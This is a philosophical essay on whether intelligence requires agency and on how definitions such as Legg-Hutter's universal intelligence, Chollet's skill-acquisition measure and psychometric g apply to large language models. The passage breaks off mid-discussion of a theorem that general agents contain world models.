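# Intelligence and Intelligent Agents: What the Difference Means for Judging Large Language Models

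## What is the difference between intelligence and an intelligent agent?

Intelligence is a capacity to understand, learn and solve problems. An intelligent agent is a particular thing that has this capacity and uses it to act, usually for some goal. People are both intelligent and agents, so speakers seldom need to distinguish the two ideas in everyday conversation. The difference matters for large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they do many things that require intelligence in a person, but there is little agreement on whether they have goals.

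In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current LLMs already have general intelligence. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth of ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticized Brockman for giving no definition or test. Chen's group did explain what they meant. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They add that greater autonomy does not make a system more intelligent.

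Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in new situations. If so, he wrote, LLMs fall short of general intelligence.

Chen's group and their critics are partly answering different questions. Chen's group ask how much a system can do and how well, while much of the criticism concerns what kind of thing is doing it. A reader could accept every test result and still doubt that there is anyone there with aims. Conner, however, disagrees with Chen's group directly. He finds it plausible that the ability to form new goals is necessary for general intelligence, though not what general intelligence consists in. Chen's group deny that this ability is necessary.

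Intelligence and an intelligent agent are easy to confuse in English because "intelligence" can name either a capacity that a person has more or less of or, as in "an intelligence", a thing that has that capacity. "Power" works the same way, since a great power is a state that has a lot of power. We can ask how many intelligences there are, when one of them began, and whether today's is the same as yesterday's, but these questions make no sense for a capacity. Belkin moved from the capacity to the thing when he told the university that "there are more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". His group's evidence is about abilities. It may well justify ascribing intelligence to something, but it doesn't establish what that thing is or how many of them are running at a given time.

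### Intelligence as a way of doing things

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that the noun "intelligence" is misleading and that the adverb "intelligently" is a better place to start. He thought "intelligent" primarily describes how somebody does something. People play chess or argue a case intelligently or stupidly, and to call a person intelligent is to say how they tend to do such things. Ryle rejected the idea that an intelligent act is an ordinary act preceded by hidden thinking. Thinking can also be done well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier act of thinking to make it intelligent, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever start.

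Ryle's point suggests that intelligence needs a doer, since an adverb has to describe an action. It does not settle whether intelligence needs an agent, because it puts no condition on where the doer's goals come from.

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind in Vienna, applies the same view to AI. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), he said that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking, so calling thinking "intelligent" evaluates it rather than naming a further ingredient in it. The evaluation also depends on context. A person who is poor at logic may be very quick to understand other people, and we readily call that emotional intelligence. IQ tests cover a narrow range of abilities, and Crane regards restricting the word to that range as a stipulation. He concludes that researchers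 who hope to discover the general nature of intelligence and then program it are looking for something that does not exist. They can study human cognitive capacities, but in his view there is no single scale of intelligence running from a bacterium to a famous philosopher.

Crane's argument rules out reading a single overall score as the amount of intelligence a thing contains. Intelligence comes in degrees, but the degrees belong to particular kinds of task. If one person is better at algebra and another at calming a frightened child, the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine how much algebra equals how much tact. Some comparisons don't need a single scale, though. A system that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, is more intelligent however anyone weighs the tasks. Health, which is also an evaluative notion, works the same way. No single number ranks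 a diabetic runner against a sedentary person with good blood sugar, but the runner is less healthy with pneumonia than without it. So Crane seems to overreach when he concludes from the lack of a single scale that there can be no superintelligence, in the sense made familiar by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine that far outdid people in nearly every domain would qualify without one.

### What counts as an agent

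"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive. Benthall and Clark (2025) point out in *Validity Is What You Need* that, in this basic sense, anything that does anything is an agent. AI researchers usually require a little more. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define an agent as something that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Benthall and Clark describe the simplest case as a loop in which sensors supply information, a decision process as simple as a reflex picks an action, and actuators carry it out. A thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off.

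A more demanding use of the word "agent" requires a system to pursue a goal, which it shows by changing its behaviour when necessary to reach the same result. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets a chair, for example, goes round it and still finishes the floor. But the goal may not be the machine's own. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, writing in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), says that a thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it, since people use the device for aims of their own. He would presumably say the same of the vacuum cleaner. So "pursues a goal" has a thin sense, which describes the pattern of behaviour, and a thick sense, which also requires the goal to be the system's own.

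Persistence and planning also help distinguish an agent. A coding agent (an LLM set up to write software) can take a bug report, search the files, try a repair, run the tests and change its plan when they fail. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng on where to draw the line. Ng says that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps is clearly an agent, that prompting a model once clearly does not make it one, and that there is a gray zone in between.

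In the strongest sense, an agent sets its own goals, as a person does when deciding to learn the cello. Cochrane counts only this as real agency. He grants that AI agents come up with unexpected sub-goals, but argues that people supply the larger aims those sub-goals serve. A sub-goal has meaning only in relation to its larger aim, just as running past a defender has meaning only as part of trying to score. The philosopher of mind Shea (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He allows that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but holds that these are imposed from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He does not think that only organic matter could have its own purposes, and he already sees "tiny hints" of them in AI.

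If Shea is right, these senses of "agent" do not form a single scale. A snail would have purposes of its own but hardly any plans, while a coding agent makes elaborate plans to serve somebody else's purpose, and no amount of planning would make that purpose its own. Two reports of Russell and Norvig's fuller list of traits differ on a similar point. Both include acting autonomously, perceiving, persisting and adapting to change, but for the last trait Bent has "create and pursue goals" and Benthall and Clark have "take on goals". An obedient machine could take on goals without ever creating any.

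Other writers make the definition of "agent" stricter by adding mental states. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a standard view on which agency requires beliefs and desires that cause intentional action, and a rival view on which agency is a spectrum from mere interactivity through autonomy and adaptability up to such mental states. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings made a similar division in 1995. Their weak notion of agency, as Bent reports it, covers autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses and initiative; the strong notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Lawyers use "agent" differently, for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An estate agent, for example, sells the client's house for the client's reasons. Cochrane, by contrast, holds that serving another's ends disqualifies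 a machine from being an agent.

Bent complains that "agent" now has so many meanings that it has stopped being useful. Of two papers on "agents" at the same AI conference, one used the word for a hierarchy of language models making medical decisions and the other for programs trained to play hide and seek. Companies each have their own definition. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent proposes that an agent must at least have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of things from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet these three conditions would still differ by degree.

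The complaint looks fair when the definitions are applied to a single case, such as a plain chatbot trained on users' approval and disapproval of its answers. Benthall and Clark observe that this chatbot counts as an agent under the classical formal definition, which requires only that a system's choices maximise reward over time, and they add that there are many trivial ways to satisfy that definition. Bent's conditions explicitly exclude basic chatbots. They would also exclude the thermostat, because it plans nothing, although the textbook definition includes it. Benthall and Clark also find the current industry sense of "agent" "watered down". They say that splitting a job among several calls to an LLM and calling each one an agent is much like breaking a program into subroutines.

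### How a large language model is trained and run

An LLM is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives out text. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sets out the usual stages of making one. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the network goes through as many as trillions of tokens, much of it from the web, and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, so as to raise this sum:

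L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that comes next in the text, the terms after the bar are the k tokens before it, and Θ is the model's weights, which may number more than a trillion. The sum rises as the network assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The formula includes no user, goal or action. But predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge about what the text describes, and networks trained this way learn word meanings, relations between concepts and facts about the world.

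At this stage the network only continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they give it examples of instructions with good responses. This also helps set the persona, the character that the model presents in its text. For example, a company can make its customer service bot sound formal and sympathetic, or witty. In preference tuning, developers commonly train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the LLM's weights to favor answers that the second model rates highly. A more direct method for mathematics and code uses an automatic checker that gives +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. These last two methods mostly use reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward, where the learner has long been called an "agent".

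After training, the weights stop changing. They are stored in a file that does nothing until software loads them onto chips and feeds in a prompt. The network then produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Van Duijn and colleagues write the whole operation as f(p) → a, a function from a prompt to an answer, and stress that the function keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the previous question because the surrounding software sends the earlier conversation with the new message.

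An instance is one such running copy, with its own conversation. Thousands of people can use the same weights at once, and no instance has access to the others' conversations. Crane takes this as a reason to doubt that there is a single point of view behind them.

The software around the model is called the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues write, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness writes the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, stores what later steps will need, and runs the model through repeated cycles of reasoning, acting and observing without a person prompting each step. The coding agent in the earlier example gets much of its persistence from the harness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues for distinguishing the model from the wrappers, tools and memory of the finished product, because confusing them leads people to wrong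 conclusions about what the system is. Someone who says that "the model" remembered a birthday may be describing a note that the harness saved and pasted into the prompt. The paper also recommends reserving "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles and not using them in casual talk about LLMs.

### Possessing intelligence and exhibiting it

To possess intelligence is to have a capacity, and to exhibit it is to produce the sort of behaviour that the capacity normally produces. A sleeping mathematician possesses intelligence without exhibiting it, while a student who copies a neighbour's proof exhibits, on paper, an understanding that she may not possess. The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to Chen's group, makes a related distinction between what it would be for an AI to have intelligence and how anyone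 could find out whether it does. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, raises the same issue for LLMs, which may be reasoning or may be producing text that looks like reasoning.

The size of this gap depends on what intelligence is. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, takes Ryle's view to be that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. On that reading, the copying student lacks intelligence because she could not keep up her performance on a different problem with no neighbour to copy from. Possessing intelligence would then just mean behaving well across a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone who thinks intelligence also depends on how the behaviour comes about, or on who it belongs to, can accept the same record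 of behaviour and still doubt that it shows intelligence.

With an LLM, it is not obvious which part of the system exhibits intelligence. The persona will present a correct proof as "my proof" whether the weights alone produced it or a harness ran forty attempts through a proof checker and kept only one.

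## Do the main definitions of intelligence already assume an agent?

A test of intelligence needs something that responds to it, so the definitions behind the tests usually include an agent in at least the weakest sense. That leaves open whether the agent's goals have to be its own, the question that divides Chen's group from critics such as Conner. Three approaches have shaped much of the work on measuring AI: a formula from theoretical computer science, a definition based on learning, and the statistics of human intelligence tests. None of them requires a system to have goals of its own. They differ more over what the intelligence belongs to, which could be a rule for choosing actions or the process that learns such rules. In the statistics of human tests, the "general" in general intelligence describes a population rather than any single member of it.

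### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would cover people, flies, robots and chatbots alike. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the definitions they had collected from psychologists into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

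Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, which gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history. E contains every environment that a computer program could specify and whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the policy's "universal intelligence".

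Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. A player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, but a better all-round player would keep count and change the guess if the coins seemed biased. Υ adds up performance over infinitely many games. Equal weights would let the sum grow without limit, so Legg and Hutter weight the games differently, and choose the weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

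The resulting ranking of agents is mostly what one would hope for. A policy that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations scores much higher. An agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward, climbing brings none and sliding down brings a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb.

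The formula doesn't show that intelligence requires agency, even though the sentence behind it mentions both an agent and goals. The reward comes from outside the agent, along with the observations, and Legg and Hutter write that the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment". They describe the agent as trying to maximise reward, but the sum doesn't depend on what a policy is trying to do, so a policy gets the same credit for reward it collects by accident as for reward it pursues. By their own account, π could be a program that outputs the digits of √e or a person pushing buttons.

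An agent's own goals can even lower its score. Legg and Hutter rank the random agent at the bottom only "among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". A grandmaster who loses on purpose to cheer up her son would have a low V in chess, however clearly she saw the winning moves. So Υ measures how much of the available reward an agent collects, which may be less than it could collect if it tried. In the terms used earlier, Υ measures intelligence exhibited, not intelligence possessed, and the two coincide only when the agent wants what the environment rewards.

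Legg and Hutter consider a system that is intelligent "in an abstract sense" but has no objective. They set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a reason to leave such a system out of a measurement, but it doesn't show that the system is impossible. The claim that its intelligence would be unobservable also seems hasty. If a system answers ninety out of a hundred hard questions correctly while being indifferent to all of them, there is plenty to observe, and the person marking the answers has supplied the objective. John McCarthy's older definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", also mentions goals but leaves open whose they are.

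### Why the better predictor can score lower

Although the formula allows many different goals, it requires the system to act. Two ideal systems illustrate this. The first, Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, only makes predictions. It begins with every computable hypothesis about where its data come from and gives simpler ones more weight. As data arrive, it reweights the hypotheses by Bayes's rule and predicts with the weighted mixture. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, no other method makes fewer prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments.

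AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, and by construction it has the highest possible Υ. It uses the same weighted mixture as a model of the world, calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action, and chooses the best. When its observations fit several environments, an action that would distinguish between them often has a high expected reward in the long run, so AIXI takes it. It gets no bonus for novelty, so it stops exploring when more information would not increase its expected reward. Programs can approximate AIXI, but no computer can run it exactly because K is not computable.

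A made-up example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, with weight 1/2, a system watches a sequence of symbols and earns reward for guessing the next one. Its guesses don't affect the sequence. In the second, with weight 1/4, it faces a row of levers, one of which gives a high reward, and it can find out which only by pulling them. A passive predictor achieves a value of 0.9 in the first environment but only 0.1 in the second, because it never pulls a lever to learn what it does. An explorer achieves 0.7 in both.

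Predictor: ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.475

Explorer: ½ × 0.7 + ¼ × 0.7 = 0.525

The better predictor has the lower universal intelligence. This may seem odd to anyone who thinks of intelligence mainly as understanding, since an astronomer who forecasts eclipses to the second is no less intelligent for being unable to move the Moon. But working out which experiment to run also takes intelligence, and a system that can't do it lacks something we would credit in a person. Here Legg and Hutter's definition does assume an agent, in the sense of something whose outputs affect what it observes next.

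But the result depends on the weights. With these values, the predictor wins whenever the guessing task weighs more than three times as much as the levers. If the shortest program for the levers were one bit longer, their weight would fall to 1/8, and the predictor would win by 0.4625 to 0.4375. Program lengths depend on the reference computer, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing it can change the relative intelligence of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, and say that nobody has found an elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe when several fit, and that doesn't by itself imply that success in simple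 worlds should count for more.

In practice, a predictor may need little added to become an agent. Genewein and colleagues cite recent theoretical work according to which a predictor could, in principle, provide most of what AIXI needs. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited version of universal prediction, and that following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning and decision-making. They regard it as an open question whether today's harnesses do this properly, or whether models learn to do it during reinforcement learning.

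### The learner and what it has learned

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used chess as an example. Early AI researchers assumed that a chess machine would need to reason, plan, evaluate positions and study books, much as strong human players do, but a machine can play well without working the way people do. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is good evidence that they can learn other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of this ability, because engineers may have programmed the skill directly.

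*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test situations differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With enough stored examples, the table could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

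In Chollet's formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program". During training, the intelligent system generates a program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself and generates the next program. When training ends, it produces a final program that it can no longer revise, and only this program is evaluated. The program's skill is its average score in the evaluation, and Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that made it. In his example of a neural network that plays games, the algorithm that builds and trains the network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program.

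On a direct reading, then, the intelligence would belong to an LLM's training process, and the weights that answer people's questions would be the product of that process. Chollet considers a program that engineers write by hand no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He says that programs that learn may be intelligent but don't have to be.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Legg and Hutter's definition. They remark that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with an LLM's architecture and training algorithm, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a trained LLM would be unfair unless AIXI had first received the same training data. But people who ask how intelligent "the model" is usually mean the trained one. If two companies use the same architecture and training algorithm on different libraries of text,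 their models may get very different exam results, even though the learner is the same. Legg and Hutter's formula still gives the trained model a universal intelligence of its own, because the model is a policy, but in Chollet's scheme it seems to have only skill.

However, a trained LLM can also learn. Chollet's own examples of an intelligent system include an engine that takes an unfamiliar puzzle and writes a program to solve it. An LLM whose weights no longer change can do this too. Given a few worked examples of a new rule in its prompt, it can write code that applies the rule to new cases. The weights are then both the product of one learner and, while running, a learner themselves. Similarly, a man who can no longer form lasting memories may solve a new puzzle and forget it by the evening, but few people would say he lacks intelligence. If a running LLM counts as a learner in this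 way, everything it absorbed in training, which is an enormous amount, becomes prior knowledge that Chollet's measure has to discount.

Recent AI results count against Chollet's 2019 view that the deep learning systems of the day were conceptually similar to his lookup table and could handle only situations close to their training data. Genewein and colleagues list, among results from 2026, a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. Nobody had solved this problem before, so no training set contained a dense sample of answers to it. The proof does not count against Chollet's definition, since a system can generalise far and still need vastly more data than a person to do so.

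Chollet assumes that the "goal" (the quotation marks are his) of an intelligent system is to generate highly skilled programs, and says he does not try to model why it should pursue this. The task provides the feedback, and whoever measures the system decides which tasks matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, concludes that Chollet's does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and adds that it doesn't state whether doing well when prompted is enough.

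Chollet's definition also requires less action than Legg and Hutter's. His set-up covers both reinforcement learning and learners that only label examples and receive corrections. The passive predictor from the toy case could therefore count as very intelligent without ever pulling a lever, if it had learned to predict well from little data.

The two definitions also call for different scales. Legg and Hutter want a single scale for every possible system, with no special place for human interests. Chollet thinks this makes no sense, because the value of being good at one range of tasks rather than another is subjective. He proposes measuring machines against people, on tasks that matter to people, and designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to do this. The puzzles assume only the basic grasp of objects, numbers, shapes and goal-directed behaviour that he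 takes to be innate in humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark so closely tied to one kind of puzzle may be too narrow, measuring only a talent for that kind of puzzle.

### The general factor in people

Psychologists have been measuring intelligence for much longer than computer scientists, and their field, psychometrics, gives the phrase "general intelligence" its most exact meaning. A statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, but does not mention goals. The evidence that the capability is general is that people who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on almost any other, such as arithmetic or spatial puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

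At the start of the twentieth century Charles Spearman proposed that the pattern has a single source, the general factor or g. In its simplest form, his model is:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼ gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's score on test j, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The person's level on the general factor is gᵢ. The loading, λⱼ, measures how strongly test j depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as a knack for this particular test or a lucky guess. If the eᵢⱼ terms for different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if every test has a loading of 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and g accounts for 49% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give similar figures as usual for human data, with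 correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

All of this is about differences between people. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, call it a category mistake to conclude that g is the part of the mind that solves problems because it explains why some people do better than others. They compare g with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help to explain differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival, and if nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still infer the variable from its effects. It wouldn't follow that each adult has a birth-weight mechanism inside them. They also quote Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known researchers on g, who wrote that a psychologist could in theory study intelligence in a single person but could never have discovered g that way.

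The strength of the general factor (g) in a population is a separate question from how able its members are. A thousand identical clones of a brilliant physicist would get identical scores on every test. Since the scores wouldn't vary, they couldn't correlate, and the population would have no general factor. Small random slips would make the scores vary a little, but the slips on one test would be unrelated to those on another, so there would still be no general factor. Yet each clone could do physics, learn Portuguese and plan a wedding. Conversely, researchers have reported general factors in dogs and in deer, whose abilities are modest by comparison.

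This is a thought experiment for people, but a thousand instances of one LLM are close to being such clones, since they all run on the same weights.

The difference between populations and individuals also appears in ordinary human data. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties do nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about a hundred days each, over roughly six months. The repeated testing let them check whether a person's good days on one task were also good days on the others, which a single round of testing can't show. The general factor, g, was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern varied from one person to the next. Schmiedek and colleagues conclude that the structure of differences between people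 cannot substitute for the structure within a person. Because the study measured only daily variation, it doesn't show that individuals lack general abilities, but it does show that g is poor evidence about how any one person's mind is organised.

Even where tests produce a general factor, g, it cannot show that human intelligence extends to every possible problem, because the tests include only tasks that people can do at all. Chollet points out that running, swimming and sit-ups would also yield a common factor, which we could call physical fitness, but a very fit person still can't survive on the surface of Venus.

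Psychometric tests implicitly assume an agent, because the person taking the test has to try. Schmiedek and colleagues note that motivation differs between people and from day to day, and an examinee who is bored or wants to be sent home will get a score that understates his ability. He has to be willing to adopt the examiner's goal during the test, but it doesn't matter whether he set that goal himself. With an LLM, the prompt and the training to follow instructions take the place of willingness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that psychometric definitions of AGI, like Chollet's, don't specify whether such prompted performance is sufficient.

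### The general factor across language models

Since 2023 several groups have applied these methods to LLMs, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they used 29 models and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. Comprehension explained the largest share of the tasks' shared variance, at 33%. The three factors also correlated with one another, so they are weaker evidence against a general factor than three independent factors would be.

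Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They took 3,862 from a public repository in March 2024, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge. Every correlation was positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are well above the human ones. This may be partly because some of the tests had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable, and none of them was spatial. Across only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The statistical model they had planned, with four narrower abilities beneath the general one, did not give an interpretable solution, and a single factor fitted poorly. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allowing some pairs of tests to correlate beyond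 what the factors explained.

Newer studies report even stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also uses principal component analysis, which tends to give a higher share than factor analysis because it doesn't exclude variance specific to each test. With five tests, the first component would account for a fifth of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated.

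Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. This finding looks solid, and it is useful because a few benchmarks can predict the rest. But as with humans, a factor found across models need not correspond to anything inside a single model, and there are further reasons for caution with LLMs.

Developers with more money and expertise tend to improve all of a model's abilities at once. They use more data, larger networks and longer training, which would produce a general factor even if the abilities inside each model were entirely separate. Suppose a model's mathematics score is its developer's overall effort plus something specific to mathematics, and its history score is the same effort plus something specific to history. If the variance of effort is three times that of each specific part, the two scores correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, about what Ilić and Gignac found. Similarly,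 large, rich cities have better hospitals, museums and airports than small, poor ones, so a statistician could extract a general factor of city quality even though no single part of a city does the work of all three.

Ilić and Gignac's data are evidence against the crudest version of this explanation, because the number of parameters, or weights, accounted for only about 25% of the variance in general ability. But they lacked adequate information on the amount and quality of training data and on fine-tuning, and they say these must matter too.

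The models in such a sample are also related, because many public models are modified versions of a few originals and inherit their strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this in three ways and got very similar results each time. However, their strictest filter compared models by name and size, so two descendants of the same original could both stay in if their names were different enough. The benchmarks may overlap too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its single factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and therefore proposes more basic cognitive tests.

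Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, the result of having studied the right material. Chollet draws a similar distinction between learning and skill. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier proposed that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of positive correlations rather than to a human level of ability. By that definition, even weak models could show AGI, but if only one model existed, there could be no AGI, however capable that model was.

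To find out whether one LLM has a general capacity, researchers would have to study that LLM. For example, they could disable parts of its network and see whether its mathematics, history and reading get worse together or one at a time. If they got worse together, that would suggest that these abilities rely on shared mechanisms, which researchers can't learn from a ranking of 591 different models.

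## Can intelligence and agency exist apart?

None of these definitions requires a system to have goals of its own, so they allow for intelligence without agency, though it may never occur. Any system that understands the world well enough may end up pursuing goals in it. It may also be that only intelligent systems can pursue goals. These two claims need separate evidence, because agency without intelligence could be possible even if intelligence without agency is not.

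### Agents that understand very little

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by a simple rule. It swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles until it faces a new direction, and swims again. Receptors on its surface let it compare a nutrient's concentration now with that of a few seconds ago, and it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Its runs towards food therefore last longer than its runs away, and on average it gets closer. It also swims towards chemicals that resemble its nutrients but that it can't digest.

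The bacterium is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition. It may also be one in a stronger sense, since Shea holds that living things have purposes of their own. But it has hardly any intelligence. It can't work out that the indigestible chemical is useless, or find an alternative when the rule fails. The thermostat is an even simpler case, although its purpose comes from people.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi puts LLMs in the same category. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that systems such as ChatGPT process text extraordinarily well but lack any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability. As evidence, he cites their made-up facts, sudden failures and occasional trouble with elementary logic and simple mathematics. Much of that evidence is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include translating a 500,000-line program into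 another programming language in under two weeks and producing a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Floridi could still defend his view, but he would have to base it on an account of what intelligence is rather than on LLMs' errors.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a reply to Floridi, van Lier (2023) rejects the claim that LLMs have no intelligence and questions whether they are agents. She proposes a narrower notion of an agent, as something that can act autonomously and that things can be "up to". So Floridi treats LLMs as an example of agency without intelligence, while van Lier could treat them as an example of nearly the reverse. They disagree about what the words mean at least as much as about the software, which makes LLMs a poor test of whether intelligence and agency can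 exist separately. A bacterium is a better test, because it counts as a very unintelligent agent under all but the strictest definitions of agency.

### Why a versatile agent needs knowledge

It's less clear how far an agent can get on rules as simple as the bacterium's. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of perception and action with no internal picture of the world. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

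Their theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The probability of moving to a given next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent receives a goal and then chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the charger and then the door, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

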